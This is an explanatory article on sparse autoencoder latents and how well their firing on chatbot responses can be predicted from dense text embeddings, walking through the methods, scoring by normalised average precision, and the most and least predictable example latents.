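# How predictable sparse autoencoder latents are, and which concepts they capture

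## Sparse autoencoder latents, text embeddings and what it means to predict one from the other

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to study it. It represents that activity as a combination of a few active units, called latents, out of many thousands. Many latents switch on for something a person can name, such as German text or mentions of dogs.

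Some latents are easy to predict from a rough summary of a text. If the summary says that a text is a guide to training puppies, a latent for dogs has probably fired in it, but the summary doesn't help predict whether a latent for semicolons has. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) measures how well the firing of each latent in a large SAE can be predicted from a dense embedding, a single vector that summarises a whole text.

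### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates the list using information from other tokens in the text. The list at a chosen layer is the token's activation vector, x. It contains what the model has computed so far about the token in its context, but people can't read this directly from the numbers.

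Single neurons, the individual entries in such a list, tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper suggests that the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons and gives each property its own direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. If so, an activation vector is roughly a constant plus a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by a strength. The problem is to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone.

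An SAE attempts this in two steps. An encoder computes the latents:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from them:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each entry of a is one latent. The function σ keeps the entries from going below zero and leaves most of them at exactly zero, so a latent is either off or on with some strength. The SAE learns the matrices W and the offsets b. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strengths. The full set of latents, called the SAE's dictionary, is usually much larger than the activation vector. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons.

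Training pushes x̂ towards x while holding down the number of active latents. A typical loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(a)

where S(a) grows with the activity of the latents (often it is just the sum of their strengths) and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and simply set all but the K largest entries to zero. The SAE at the centre of the study by Jiang and colleagues has 65,536 latents. The company Goodfire trained it on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using a public collection of a million chat conversations.

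Sparsity is meant to make latents match concepts. Without it, a dictionary larger than the activation vector could copy its input perfectly using latents that correspond to nothing in particular. The usual motivation, given in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), is that a whole corpus covers a great many concepts but any one sentence contains only a few. A code limited to a few latents per token therefore does well when each latent stands for something that recurs as a unit. Bricken and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Recovering a long vector from a shorter one is normally impossible, because there are more unknowns than equations, and it becomes possible only because the long vector is mostly zeros.

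This is only a tendency. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can learn nine latents, one per combination, and use only one, which is sparser but merges two concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They also found a real case, a latent for "Einstein" that they could break down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many latents also fire frequently despite the sparsity constraint. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and concluded that they often reflect meaningful signals in the model rather than training noise.

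### A latent is not the concept in its label

Papers in this field use the word "feature" inconsistently. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a concept that the model actually operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it. Other papers use "feature" for the latent itself. Here, "latent" always means a unit in the SAE, with its numerical activations, and "concept" means a property of the text that people can describe, such as being in German.

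A label connects the latent to the text embedding. To write one, Jiang and colleagues follow *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). They show a language model ten passages where the latent fires and ten where it does not, and ask it what sets the firing passages apart. To score the label, they give a language model only the label and some texts, and count how often it correctly predicts whether the latent fires.

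A label is therefore a hypothesis about the latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that such scores measure a latent only indirectly, since how the label is written can change them. Even a reasonable label can be wrong for some texts. A latent labelled "mentions of dogs" may stay off in a text about poodles because a more specific latent fires in its place, a failure known as feature absorption. Finding that this latent is hard to predict therefore doesn't show that it is hard to predict whether a text mentions dogs.

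### From tokens to one vector per text

An SAE produces a set of latent activations for every token, but answering questions about documents requires one set per document. Jiang and colleagues use max-pooling, which keeps each latent's highest activation across all tokens in the text.

The table shows how the latents in a dictionary of only three might activate on this text: "Our dog bit the postman. I sent him a letter. It opened with 'Lieber Herr Braun' and blamed the dog." The numbers are invented, and each is a latent's highest activation within a sentence.

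| Latent (by its label) | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Whole text, max-pooled | On/off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of dogs | 7.1 | 0 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 1 |
| Words in German | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Max-pooling turns the text into the vector (7.1, 3.8, 0). On/off coding then replaces every value above zero with 1, which gives (1, 1, 0). Jiang and colleagues use the max-pooled values to search for documents and the on/off version to predict latents.

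Both steps discard information. The final vector does not record that the dog came up twice or where the German appeared. More importantly, a three-word German greeting activates the German latent just as a letter written entirely in German would. Max-pooling is very sensitive to small local events, which matters when predicting whether a latent fired anywhere in the text.

The text can come from any source. Jiang and colleagues use Llama only as a "reader model", passing in documents written by people or other language models and recording which latents fire.

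### What a dense embedding preserves

A dense embedding also represents a text as one vector, but its individual entries have no assigned meaning. The distances between vectors carry the meaning, since an embedding model places texts with similar content close together.

Contrastive training is the dominant way to get this property, according to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026). It starts from a pretrained language model, pulls the vectors of paired texts together and pushes the others apart. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's embedding model is built. Jiang and colleagues use this model as one of their baselines for document search, though their default embedding is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Google's model computes a vector for each token, averages these vectors over the text and applies a linear map to the average, which produces 3,072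 numbers.

Training uses pairs of a query q and a matching passage p⁺. In the first stage these are titles and passages from a billion-scale collection of web pages. Leaving out some refinements, the loss for one query is

−log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the sum runs over the passages paired with the queries in the training batch, including the query's own, and τ is a constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the query lies much closer to its own passage than to the others. A later stage adds hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the right one in meaning but do not answer the query.

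So the training favours information that helps distinguish the right passage from the wrong ones. When matching a title to its article, that is mostly subject matter. The number of semicolons in the article hardly ever helps, so training does little to make the vector encode it clearly. Averaging over tokens also weakens brief features. A three-token greeting in a 500-token letter supplies 0.6% of the average, whereas under max-pooling it switches a latent fully on.

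Embeddings may contain more than topics. The Google model starts from the weights of Gemini, a general language model, and its later training includes classification tasks such as sentiment. Its attention also runs in both directions, so the vectors of tokens before and after the greeting can carry information about it into the average. How much of this information survives has to be measured.

### What "predictable" means

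Once the reader model and the SAE are fixed, the text determines whether each latent fires. A latent can therefore be unpredictable only because the input given to the predictor has lost the relevant information or because the predictor cannot extract it. For this reason, predictability is defined only for a stated method and a stated input. It is how well the method can predict the latent's firing from that input, on texts the method was not fitted to.

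Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the theory for this. Their example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's classical information theory the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them. To an analyst without the key they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. Let Y be the thing to predict and X the input. The remaining uncertainty is

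H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any predictor f in V achieves

where f[X](Y) is the probability that f gives to the true outcome after seeing X. Usable information is the drop in uncertainty that the input brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

with ∅ standing for no input at all. When V contains every possible predictor, this becomes Shannon's mutual information.

Here Y is whether a latent fires on a text. If the latent fires in 10% of texts, a predictor with no input can do no better than assign a probability of 10% to every text, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.47 bits. An embedding supplies somewhere between 0 bits, if it doesn't help, and the full 0.47, if it allows perfect prediction. For a latent that fires in 1% of texts, the maximum is only about 0.08 bits, so rare and common latents can't be compared directly in bits. Accuracy is even worse for comparing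 them, because a predictor that always predicts "off" is right 99% of the time on the rare latent. Jiang and colleagues therefore score their classifier by normalised average precision, a measure of ranking on which chance scores about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Under this definition, processing a message can add usable information, as decryption does, even though classical theory holds that processing can never add information. A low score from an embedding may therefore be due to the classifier. An embedding has thousands of real-valued entries, and two different texts will almost never receive exactly the same vector, so information is seldom lost in the strict sense. The usual problem is probably that a difference between texts shrinks until a simple classifier cannot find it from the available examples. A more flexible classifier might find it, though Xu and colleagues warn that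 complex model families can overfit a limited sample. If a stronger method raises the score, the embedding already contained the information, but if it does not, we still don't know whether the information is there.

### The direction of prediction, and other inputs

This differs from probing, which is far more common in the literature and runs in the opposite direction. A probe starts from a concept chosen in advance and uses a model's activations or SAE latents to predict whether that concept is present. Peng and colleagues review a large test of probing by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who assembled 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers trained on the latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's reconstruction containing strictly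 less information than the original activations. That can't be the full explanation, because an encoder could in principle discard some information and still make a concept easier to extract. The experiments indicate that any such gain was too small to matter on these tasks.

Successful prediction in one direction implies little about the other. Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be asymmetric, with Y easy to predict from X but X very hard to predict from Y. A latent that ranks low in predictability from embeddings is therefore not necessarily a poor one. For example, a latent that fires on every semicolon would be a flawless probe for semicolons but could still rank at the bottom.

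Researchers have also predicted latents from inputs other than embeddings, and a low score means something different for each. Paulo and colleagues use a latent's written description as a yes/no classifier that should separate the texts where the latent fires from those where it does not. The language model applying the description is given the text itself, so a low score suggests that the description is poor, that the model misapplied it, or that no short description fits the latent. Predicting a latent from human labels, such as grammatical or topical categories, tests whether it follows a distinction that people had already drawn. Predicting it from another model's activations tests whether that model represents the same distinction in a form the predictor can use.

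The last input is another training run of the SAE on the same model and text. A latent with no counterpart in the second run therefore depends partly on chance in training. Leask and colleagues made a similar comparison between dictionaries of different sizes, matching latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For SAEs trained on the small model GPT-2, they classed a latent in the larger dictionary as new if its closest match in the smaller one had a similarity below 0.7.

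## How latents are ranked by a classifier on text embeddings

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues test how predictable each latent is by training a classifier to predict from a text's dense embedding whether the latent fires anywhere in that text. They rank the latents by how well the classifiers do on new texts.

They expected generic or syntactic latents to score low. A language model has to represent which words are nouns, for example, but this has little to do with a text's subject. They also expected very specific latents to score low, because max-pooling preserves them but an embedding may lose them.

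### From 10,000 responses to columns of ones and zeros

The texts are 10,000 responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. Llama 3.3 70B processes each response, and the SAE on its layer 50 turns the activations at every token into 65,536 latents. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post on the same project, reports an average of 121 active latents per token. Every response is shorter than 2,048 tokens, the limit of the Goodfire interface the group used.

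After max-pooling and on/off coding, each response is a row of 65,536 ones and zeros. Each column of the table corresponds to one latent and is a separate prediction problem. The share of ones in a column is the latent's frequency, f.

Latents have much higher frequencies per text than per token, because a text counts as positive if the latent fires on any of its tokens. With 121 of 65,536 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on about one token in 540. If a latent fires on one token in 3,000 and its firings fall at random, it will appear in about 10% of 300-token responses.

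With on/off coding, even the faintest activation counts as a firing. If some of these faint activations are noise, no summary of the text could predict them. A higher threshold for "on" would remove many of them and could change the ranking.

Jiang and colleagues do not name the embedding model in the appendix. They probably used their default, text-embedding-3-large, but one of their baselines uses a smaller OpenAI model, so this isn't certain.

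### Fitting the classifiers

The group trained the classifiers on 80% of the responses (8,000) and kept the other 20% (2,000) for testing. They call the method "one vs. rest", a name from problems where each item belongs to exactly one of several classes and a separate classifier distinguishes each class from all the others. Latents aren't mutually exclusive, so here the method makes a separate yes/no prediction for each latent.

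The appendix doesn't give the form of the classifier either. The simplest candidate is logistic regression, which computes the probability that the latent fires as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·s + b)))

where s is the embedding, and w and b are a list of weights and an offset that the classifier learns for this latent. The group trained with AdamW, an optimiser that researchers mostly use for neural networks. That fits a logistic regression, but it would also fit a network with hidden layers.

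A low score from a logistic regression means something different from a low score from a network with a shared hidden layer, because a logistic regression can only use a text's position along one direction in the embedding space. With the network, the latents in a group would also affect one another's scores, because they would all shape the same layer.

Most latents are off in most texts. To compensate, Jiang and colleagues gave the positive examples, the texts where the latent fires, a weight in inverse proportion to the latent's frequency. They don't write out the loss, but the usual form for one text is

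−[ (1/f) · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. For a latent that fires in 0.5% of texts, each positive example then counts 200 times as much as a negative one. The 40 positives in the training set together carry about as much weight as the 7,960 negatives. This makes the predicted probabilities much too high, but that does no harm here because the final score depends only on the order in which the classifier puts the texts.

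Overfitting is a bigger worry because an embedding has thousands of entries. Even a logistic regression therefore has thousands of weights, and it could fit 40 positive examples using chance patterns in the sample. Weight decay counters this by shrinking the weights a little at every training step. The group chose the strength of the decay by 3-fold cross-validation. They divided the training texts into three parts, trained on two and scored the third, and repeated this until each part had been scored once. They kept the strength with the best average score across all latents.

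That choice is a compromise, because a latent with few positive examples probably needs stronger decay than one with a thousand. A latent whose best setting is far from the average one will score lower than it could with the same embedding.

### Average precision and its normalised form

The score starts from a ranking of the test texts. For each latent, the classifier puts the texts in order, from the one where it considers a firing most likely to the one where it considers it least likely. Average precision (AP) measures how close to the top the true firings are. At each text where the latent really fires, one takes the precision so far, which is the share of texts from the top down to that point where the latent fires. AP is the mean of these values:

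AP = (1/R) Σ (number of firings among the top k texts) / k

Here R is the number of texts where the latent fires, and the sum runs over the positions k of those texts.

Suppose the latent fires in two of ten test texts. If the classifier ranks these two 1st and 4th, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, and AP is their mean, 0.75. If it ranks them 5th and 6th, precision is 1/5 and 2/6, and AP is 0.27.

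AP is hard to compare between latents because a latent that fires in most texts gets a high AP even from a random order. Normalised average precision (NAP) corrects for this:

NAP = (AP − f) / (1 − f)

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a ranking whose AP is equal to the latent's frequency scores 0. Jiang and colleagues take f from the held-out texts. In the example f is 0.2, which gives these values:

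| Positions of the two texts where the latent fires | AP | NAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 4th | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Random order, on average | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The last row is above 0, even though NAP is supposed to put chance at 0, because average AP under chance is well above f in a sample this small. Random orders quite often place a firing at or near the top, which raises AP a lot. The second ranking has a positive NAP but is still worse than the average shuffle.

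This problem almost disappears in a larger sample. In a random order of N texts, the text at position k is a firing with probability R/N. If it is one, the expected precision there is

[1 + (k − 1)(R − 1)/(N − 1)] / k

Summing over all positions and normalising gives a simple result:

average NAP under chance = (H_N − 1) / (N − 1)

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For ten texts this is 0.21, and for 2,000 texts it is 0.0036. The number of firings, R, has dropped out of the formula, so chance gives the same average NAP for every latent in the test set, rare or common.

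### Why the latents are compared within frequency bins

Rare and common latents therefore share the same chance level and maximum. The values in between are still not comparable, and Jiang and colleagues report results separately for groups of latents with similar frequency, citing differences in baselines and in the number of positive training examples. Normalising corrects for the baselines but doesn't change the number of examples. A latent that fires in 15% of texts gives its classifier about 1,200 positive examples, while one that fires in 0.5% gives it 40.

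AP also depends on how often a latent fires, in a way that subtracting f doesn't remove. Suppose two equally good classifiers, at some cut-off, each find 80% of the texts where their latent fires and wrongly include 5% of the others. If the latent fires in 15% of the 2,000 test texts, its classifier selects 240 correct texts and 85 wrong ones, a precision of 74%. If the latent fires in 0.5%, its classifier selects 8 correct texts and about 100 wrong ones, a precision of 7%. NAP subtracts only 0.005 from the rare latent's AP, which hardly matters next to a gap of this size.

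The area under the ROC curve (AUC), another common measure, avoids this effect. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text where the latent fires ranks above a randomly chosen text where it doesn't, which does not depend on how many texts of each kind there are. Reporting AUC next to NAP would have made the bins easier to compare, although rare latents would still have been at a disadvantage because they have few examples. The argument for AP is that it reflects how useful the ranking would be to someone reading from the top.

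The bins are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. In the three bins for which the paper prints example latents, the upper edge is about 1.41 times the lower one, so the frequency doubles every two bins. Latent frequencies vary by orders of magnitude, so bins of equal width would have put most of the rare latents together. Because the bins are narrow, latents in the same bin have roughly the same number of training examples, and a given precision is roughly as hard to reach for each of them.

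The table converts the frequencies to numbers of texts, assuming the firings divide evenly between the training and test sets. The first row is a latent at the limit of what the experiment can rank, and the other rows are the three bins with printed examples.

| Latent frequency | Positive training texts | Positive test texts | Weight of each positive (1/f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 10 | 200 |
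| 1.6% to 2.2% | 128 to 176 | 32 to 44 | 45 to 63 |
| 6.2% to 8.8% | 496 to 704 | 124 to 176 | 11 to 16 |
| 12.5% to 17.7% | 1,000 to 1,416 | 250 to 354 | 6 to 8 |

### Latents too rare to rank

The limit in the first row exists because Jiang and colleagues removed every latent that fires in fewer than ten of the 2,000 test texts (0.5%) before scoring. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether rarer latents are easier or harder to predict.

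The cutoff is slightly blurred because the split is random. A latent that fires in 50 of the 10,000 responses has an expected ten firings in the test set and passes slightly more than half the time. A latent with 70 firings passes about 90% of the time, and one with 30 passes only about 6% of the time. When a latent with 30 firings passes, at least ten are in the test set, leaving at most 20 for training. Its classifier will then probably do badly whatever the embedding contains.

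A rule like this is necessary because a score based on two or three firings would be mostly luck. But the floor depends on the sample size and could be much lower. With 100,000 responses, the same rule would set it at 0.05%. The text of the appendix doesn't include how many of the 65,536 latents remain after the removal, so it is hard to tell how much of the dictionary the ranking covers.

### The spread of scores

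The main result is that NAP varies within every frequency bin. Jiang and colleagues plot a cumulative curve for each bin, showing the share of its latents that score at or below each NAP value. Each curve rises over a range of scores, from which they conclude that some latents are more predictable than others. If frequency alone determined predictability, the latents in a bin would all have about the same score, and the curve would jump from 0 to 1 at that score. They also compare label quality for the most and least predictable latents, and find no sign that the unpredictable latents are simply the uninterpretable ones.

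The text gives no figures for the spread. The experiment therefore supports claims about order, such as that one latent is more predictable than another of similar frequency, but not claims about what percentage of the SAE's findings embeddings capture.

Such a percentage would be hard to interpret anyway, because the curves count latents and a concept can have many latents. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* mentions that 537 different latents in this SAE have the label "Offensive request from the user". If embeddings are good at identifying offensive requests, that one concept could add hundreds of high scores.

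Part of the spread must also be noise. When a latent has ten positive test texts, each counts for a tenth of its AP, so AP can fall by about 0.1 if one of them drops from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. In the bin from 12.5% to 17.7%, each latent has at least 250 positives, and a single text hardly matters. The appendix describes only one split of the data, so it doesn't show how much a latent's score would change on another. Noise affects the ends of the ranking most, since a latent is more likely to land in the top or bottom tenth of its bin if chance has raised or lowered its score. Repeating the experiment with several random splits would show which latents stay in those tenths.

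A latent can also score above chance for reasons that have little to do with its concept. The most obvious is text length, because every latent has more chances to fire in a longer text. Suppose a latent fires at random on one token in a thousand, and half of the texts have 50 tokens and half have 500. It fires in about 5% of the short texts and 39% of the long ones, so f is 0.22. A classifier that only ranks the long texts above the short ones would reach an AP of about 0.38, which is a NAP of 0.21. A classifier on embeddings could probably tell a one-line answer from a long essay. A baseline classifier that uses only the number of tokens would be a useful comparison for each latent's score, but the appendix doesn't report one.

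Subject matter can help in the same way. Most semicolons in chatbot responses are probably in code, and it should be easy to tell from an embedding whether a response contains code. A latent for semicolons could therefore score fairly well even if the embedding retains nothing about punctuation. Low scores are easier to interpret, because they mean that the classifier found neither the concept nor a good substitute for it.

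### What might change the ranking

A more flexible classifier would probably raise some scores, especially if the original one was linear. For example, a latent might fire when a text switches between English and German. If the embeddings of mixed texts lie halfway between those of English and German texts, no single direction separates the mixed texts from both groups, but a network with a hidden layer could learn to pick them out. The ranking would change only if the gains were uneven, which seems likely because a latent that already scores near 1 has little left to gain.

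More training data could have a similar effect, mainly for rare latents. An easy test is to train on 2,000, 4,000 and then 8,000 responses and see whether the scores are still rising. If a latent's score has levelled off, more examples of the same kind probably won't help, and the limit is the embedding or the type of classifier. The appendix doesn't include this test.

Another embedding model might keep different information, and some newer ones accept an instruction about what to represent. Embeddings may also contain more word-level detail than their usual description suggests. The full title of *Latent Terms* (2026) claims that dense retrievers, which are embedding models for search, contain "trivially extractable" vocabularies suited to BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If that is true of the single vector for a whole text, latents tied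 to particular words should be fairly predictable from that vector.

The choice of texts matters at least as much. Goodfire trained the SAE on chat conversations, which are very similar to Chatbot Arena responses. On a collection of court judgments, many latents for legal phrases would rise above the 0.5% floor, and many latents for chatbot habits would fall below it. Shortcuts would also change, since recognising code would no longer help to predict semicolons if every text were code. Longer texts could lower some scores, since *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* suggests that embeddings may lose properties of long and convoluted texts.

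There seems to be no published replication of the experiment. Jiang and colleagues repeated their main checks, but not this experiment, with two smaller SAEs, of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their software package, *InterpEmbed*, would make a replication fairly easy because it can load the same Llama SAE and returns a table with one row per document and one column per latent. A replication would still require guessing the embedding model and the type of classifier or, better, testing several of each to see which latents keep their rank.

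## Which concepts are most and least predictable from a text embedding

Jiang and colleagues show 15 example latents from the most predictable tenth of their frequency bins and 14 from the least predictable tenth. Many fit the idea that an embedding mainly records what a text is about. Latents for music, energy and medicines are easy to predict, while latents for URLs and command-line flags are hard. Others are surprising, such as a latent for the punctuation at the end of German sentences, which is easy to predict, and one for businesses, which is hard.

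### The printed examples

The labels in the table are paraphrases. The number in brackets is the label score, which is the percentage accuracy of predictions made from the label alone. Latents in the same row are not paired.

| Share of responses | Among the most predictable | Among the least predictable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% to 2.2% | Punctuation ending German sentences or phrases (75) | Colours in programming or styling code (100) |
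| | Musical artists and music production (82.5) | Attempting something, often something hard (100) |
| | Renewable and non-renewable energy (77.5) | Namespaces, libraries and modules in code (75) |
| | Words that belong to code (72.5) | Statements of what something inherently is (80) |
| | Turning to a contrasting or alternative idea (75) | Mathematical equations and expressions (85) |
| 6.2% to 8.8% | Code that defines or connects neural network layers (85) | Fictional or symbolic representations of people or data (80) |
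| | Movement, change or force, as in "dynamics" (85) | "The" before a general or abstract noun (80) |
| | Descriptions of a preceding noun (75) | Which languages the chatbot can use (90) |
| | Religious ceremonies and practices (90) | Command-line arguments and flags (95) |
| | Silver, copper or bronze (87.5) | Commercial enterprises and economic activity (95) |
| 12.5% to 17.7% | The chemical industry and its products (95) | Analysing or understanding something (75) |
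| | "Millions" or "military" in various languages (87.5) | Knowledge cut-off dates (92.5) |
| | Drugs and medications (75) | URLs (97.5) |
| | Skills and attributes, often in combat or training (77.5) | Phrases that elaborate, such as "for example" (72.5) |
| | Conditional statements and hypothetical scenarios (87.5) | |

These latents are a small part of the ranking. They come from three bins, and about 15 bins of this width would cover the range from the 0.5% floor to 100%. The table doesn't give individual NAP scores, so it doesn't show how far apart the two ends are. Jiang and colleagues also printed only latents with label scores above 70%, which they call "good" latents.

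### Are the unpredictable latents just bad ones?

Jiang and colleagues report that the most and least predictable latents do not seem to differ significantly in quality. They sampled 20 latents from the top tenth of the ranking and 20 from the bottom tenth, had a language model write new labels for them, and scored the labels. The check matters because a latent that fires on unrelated things would be hard to predict from almost anything. If the bottom of the ranking consisted of such latents, it would show much more about the SAE's failures than about embeddings.

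A comparison this small can only detect large differences. Suppose half of the unpredictable latents have bad labels and only a fifth of the predictable ones do. In the sample that would be 10 of 20 against 4 of 20. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for this, so even a gap of that size would not pass the usual threshold of 0.05. (The wording leaves open whether the group drew 20 latents per tenth in total or in each frequency bin, which would make the check stronger. The text gives no test statistic.)

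The individual scores are also noisy. All the printed scores are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if the group tested each label on 40 texts. With 40 texts, a label whose true accuracy is 80% can easily score from about 68% to 92%.

So the check makes it unlikely that nearly all unpredictable latents are bad, but bad latents could still be much more common among the least predictable latents than among the most predictable. We can't tell from the table, because the 70% cutoff removed the worst labels from both groups. The unpredictable latents in the table have a higher average label score than the predictable ones (87% against 82%), but that could be true even if the cutoff had removed most of the unpredictable group.

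The examples better support the narrower claim that at least some latents are easy to describe but still among the hardest to predict from an embedding. The labels for colours in code and for attempting something both scored 100%, and the label for URLs scored 97.5%.

### How far to trust the labels

Even a label with a high score may not describe exactly where the latent fires. For each of its probing tasks, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) picks the latent that does the task best on its own and has GPT-4o describe it. Some descriptions fit the task, but others are incorrect.

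The frequencies in the table also suggest that several labels are too broad. Almost every long English text contains "the" before an abstract noun, yet the latent with that label fires in fewer than 9% of responses. The latent for contrasting ideas fires in about 2%, though "but" and "however" must be far more common than that. These latents presumably respond to something narrower than their labels describe.

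Other labels look too narrow. If they were exact, at least one response in eight would mention the chemical industry or its products, and at least one in seventeen would contain code for neural network layers. These latents probably also fire, perhaps weakly, on loosely related text, and on/off coding counts every such firing.

A label that is much too broad can still score well if the scoring uses equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts, as the labelling step does. For example, a label that matches every firing text and 20% of the others scores 90%. But if the latent fires in 2% of 10,000 responses, the label matches those 200 responses and 1,960 others, so it applies to more than ten times as many responses as the latent fires on.

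The table is therefore about latents with approximate descriptions. That the latent labelled "conditional statements" is predictable does not establish that conditional statements are.

### The generic-or-specific hypothesis

Jiang and colleagues expected both generic latents, such as one for nouns, and highly specific ones to be hard to predict. They conclude that the results qualitatively fit this intuition, but warn that it is hard to determine exactly which types of latents are predictable.

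Judging by their labels, six of the 14 unpredictable latents at the bottom of the ranking are generic: attempting something, what something inherently is, "the" before a general noun, symbolic representations, analysing or understanding, and phrases that elaborate. Another six are specific: colours in code, software libraries, command-line flags, URLs, cut-off dates, and the languages a chatbot can use. The remaining two, businesses and mathematical expressions, are neither.

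Many of the predictable latents are also either very generic or very specific. Contrasting ideas, conditional statements and descriptions of a preceding noun are about as generic as any of the least predictable latents. German end punctuation, neural network layers, three named metals and the odd pair of "millions" and "military" are all quite specific. By this count, seven of the 15 most predictable latents fit the description, compared with 12 of the 14 least predictable. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sorting is subjective and easily biased by knowing which group a latent comes from. The hypothesis is also hard to refute because it covers both extremes and excludes only a vaguely defined middle.

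The two groups differ more clearly in subject matter. About eight of the predictable latents concern topics a text could be about: music, energy, ceremonies, chemicals, medicines, combat skills, dynamics and, more loosely, code. Among the unpredictable latents, only those for businesses and mathematics concern topics this broad.

A better test would cover all the ranked latents, and it could reuse a method from another experiment by Jiang and colleagues. To filter latents, they ask a language model whether a label concerns a specific concept, topic, object or style, or only generic formatting, grammar or wording. Other researchers draw a similar distinction between semantic and structural latents. If the model sorted every label without access to the scores, one could compare the predictability of the two groups within each bin.

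Even that test would miss the most generic latents. Some of the very frequent latents that Sun and colleagues studied follow a token's position, its part of speech or high-level shifts in the text. When they removed the directions spanned by such latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned almost no latents of this kind, which is good evidence that they reflect something in the model. But a latent that fires at random on one token in ten appears in 99.5% of 50-token texts, so after on/off coding its column is nearly all ones and there is almost nothing to predict.

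A latent for nouns would have this problem. The generic latents in the table have generic labels, but they fire in at most 17.7% of responses. The experiment therefore can't really test the hypothesis on its leading example.

### Why German punctuation might be easy

Jiang and colleagues don't explain individual latents, so these explanations are inferences. The German punctuation latent is the easiest to explain. Nearly every German text contains punctuation, so after max-pooling, a latent that fires on the end of any German sentence is on when the text contains German and off otherwise. The classifier therefore only has to recognise the language, even if the embedding loses the punctuation itself. The latent's frequency of about 2% also seems plausible as the share of responses in German.

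There is good evidence that embeddings carry information about a text's language. *LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used a multilingual embedding model to search a collection of documents in ten languages with Chinese queries. On average, the top 20 results included 17.0 wrong answers in Chinese and 0.4 in any other language.

They then trained an SAE on the embeddings and looked for units that fire in at least 99.9% of the texts in one or more languages. With these units switched off, the wrong answers were 5.3 in Chinese and 7.9 in other languages. Passing the embeddings through the SAE without switching anything off had almost no effect on search quality, so the improvement came from switching off the language units.

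German was not one of the ten languages, and the effect varies by language. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, Chinese queries improved from 0.34 to 0.69, but French queries only from 0.68 to 0.73. Language may have less influence on similarity between texts that share the Latin alphabet. A classifier trained to find German can still use a language signal that is too weak to dominate a search.

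*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) tests this more directly. A classifier trained on sentence embeddings from Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, distinguished more than 200 languages with high performance at every layer. Language remained the main factor organising the embeddings even when the sentences all had the same content. Llama isn't a dedicated embedding model, and its vectors may differ from the ones Jiang and colleagues used, but the explanation only requires that embeddings represent language strongly, and both kinds do.

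In the table, the latent for the languages the chatbot can use is among the least predictable. It tracks statements about languages, and such statements can occur in text written in any language.

### Why a URL might be hard

A URL can appear in a response on any subject, often only once. Unlike German punctuation, it is only weakly related to the rest of the text. To predict it well, the classifier probably needs information about the URL itself, but a single URL may have very little effect on an embedding of the whole text.

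Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, show how averaging produces this effect. Take a text of k sentences, give each sentence a vector of length 1, and average the vectors. Let C_pair be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two of the sentences, and C_mean the average cosine distance between a sentence and the pooled vector. Then

C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) · C_pair)

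The more the sentences differ from one another, the further the pooled vector lies from them on average, and it lies furthest from the sentence least like the rest. If nine sentences of a recipe have the same vector and a tenth, containing a link, has a vector at right angles to it, the pooled vector has a cosine of 0.99 with the nine but only 0.11 with the tenth.

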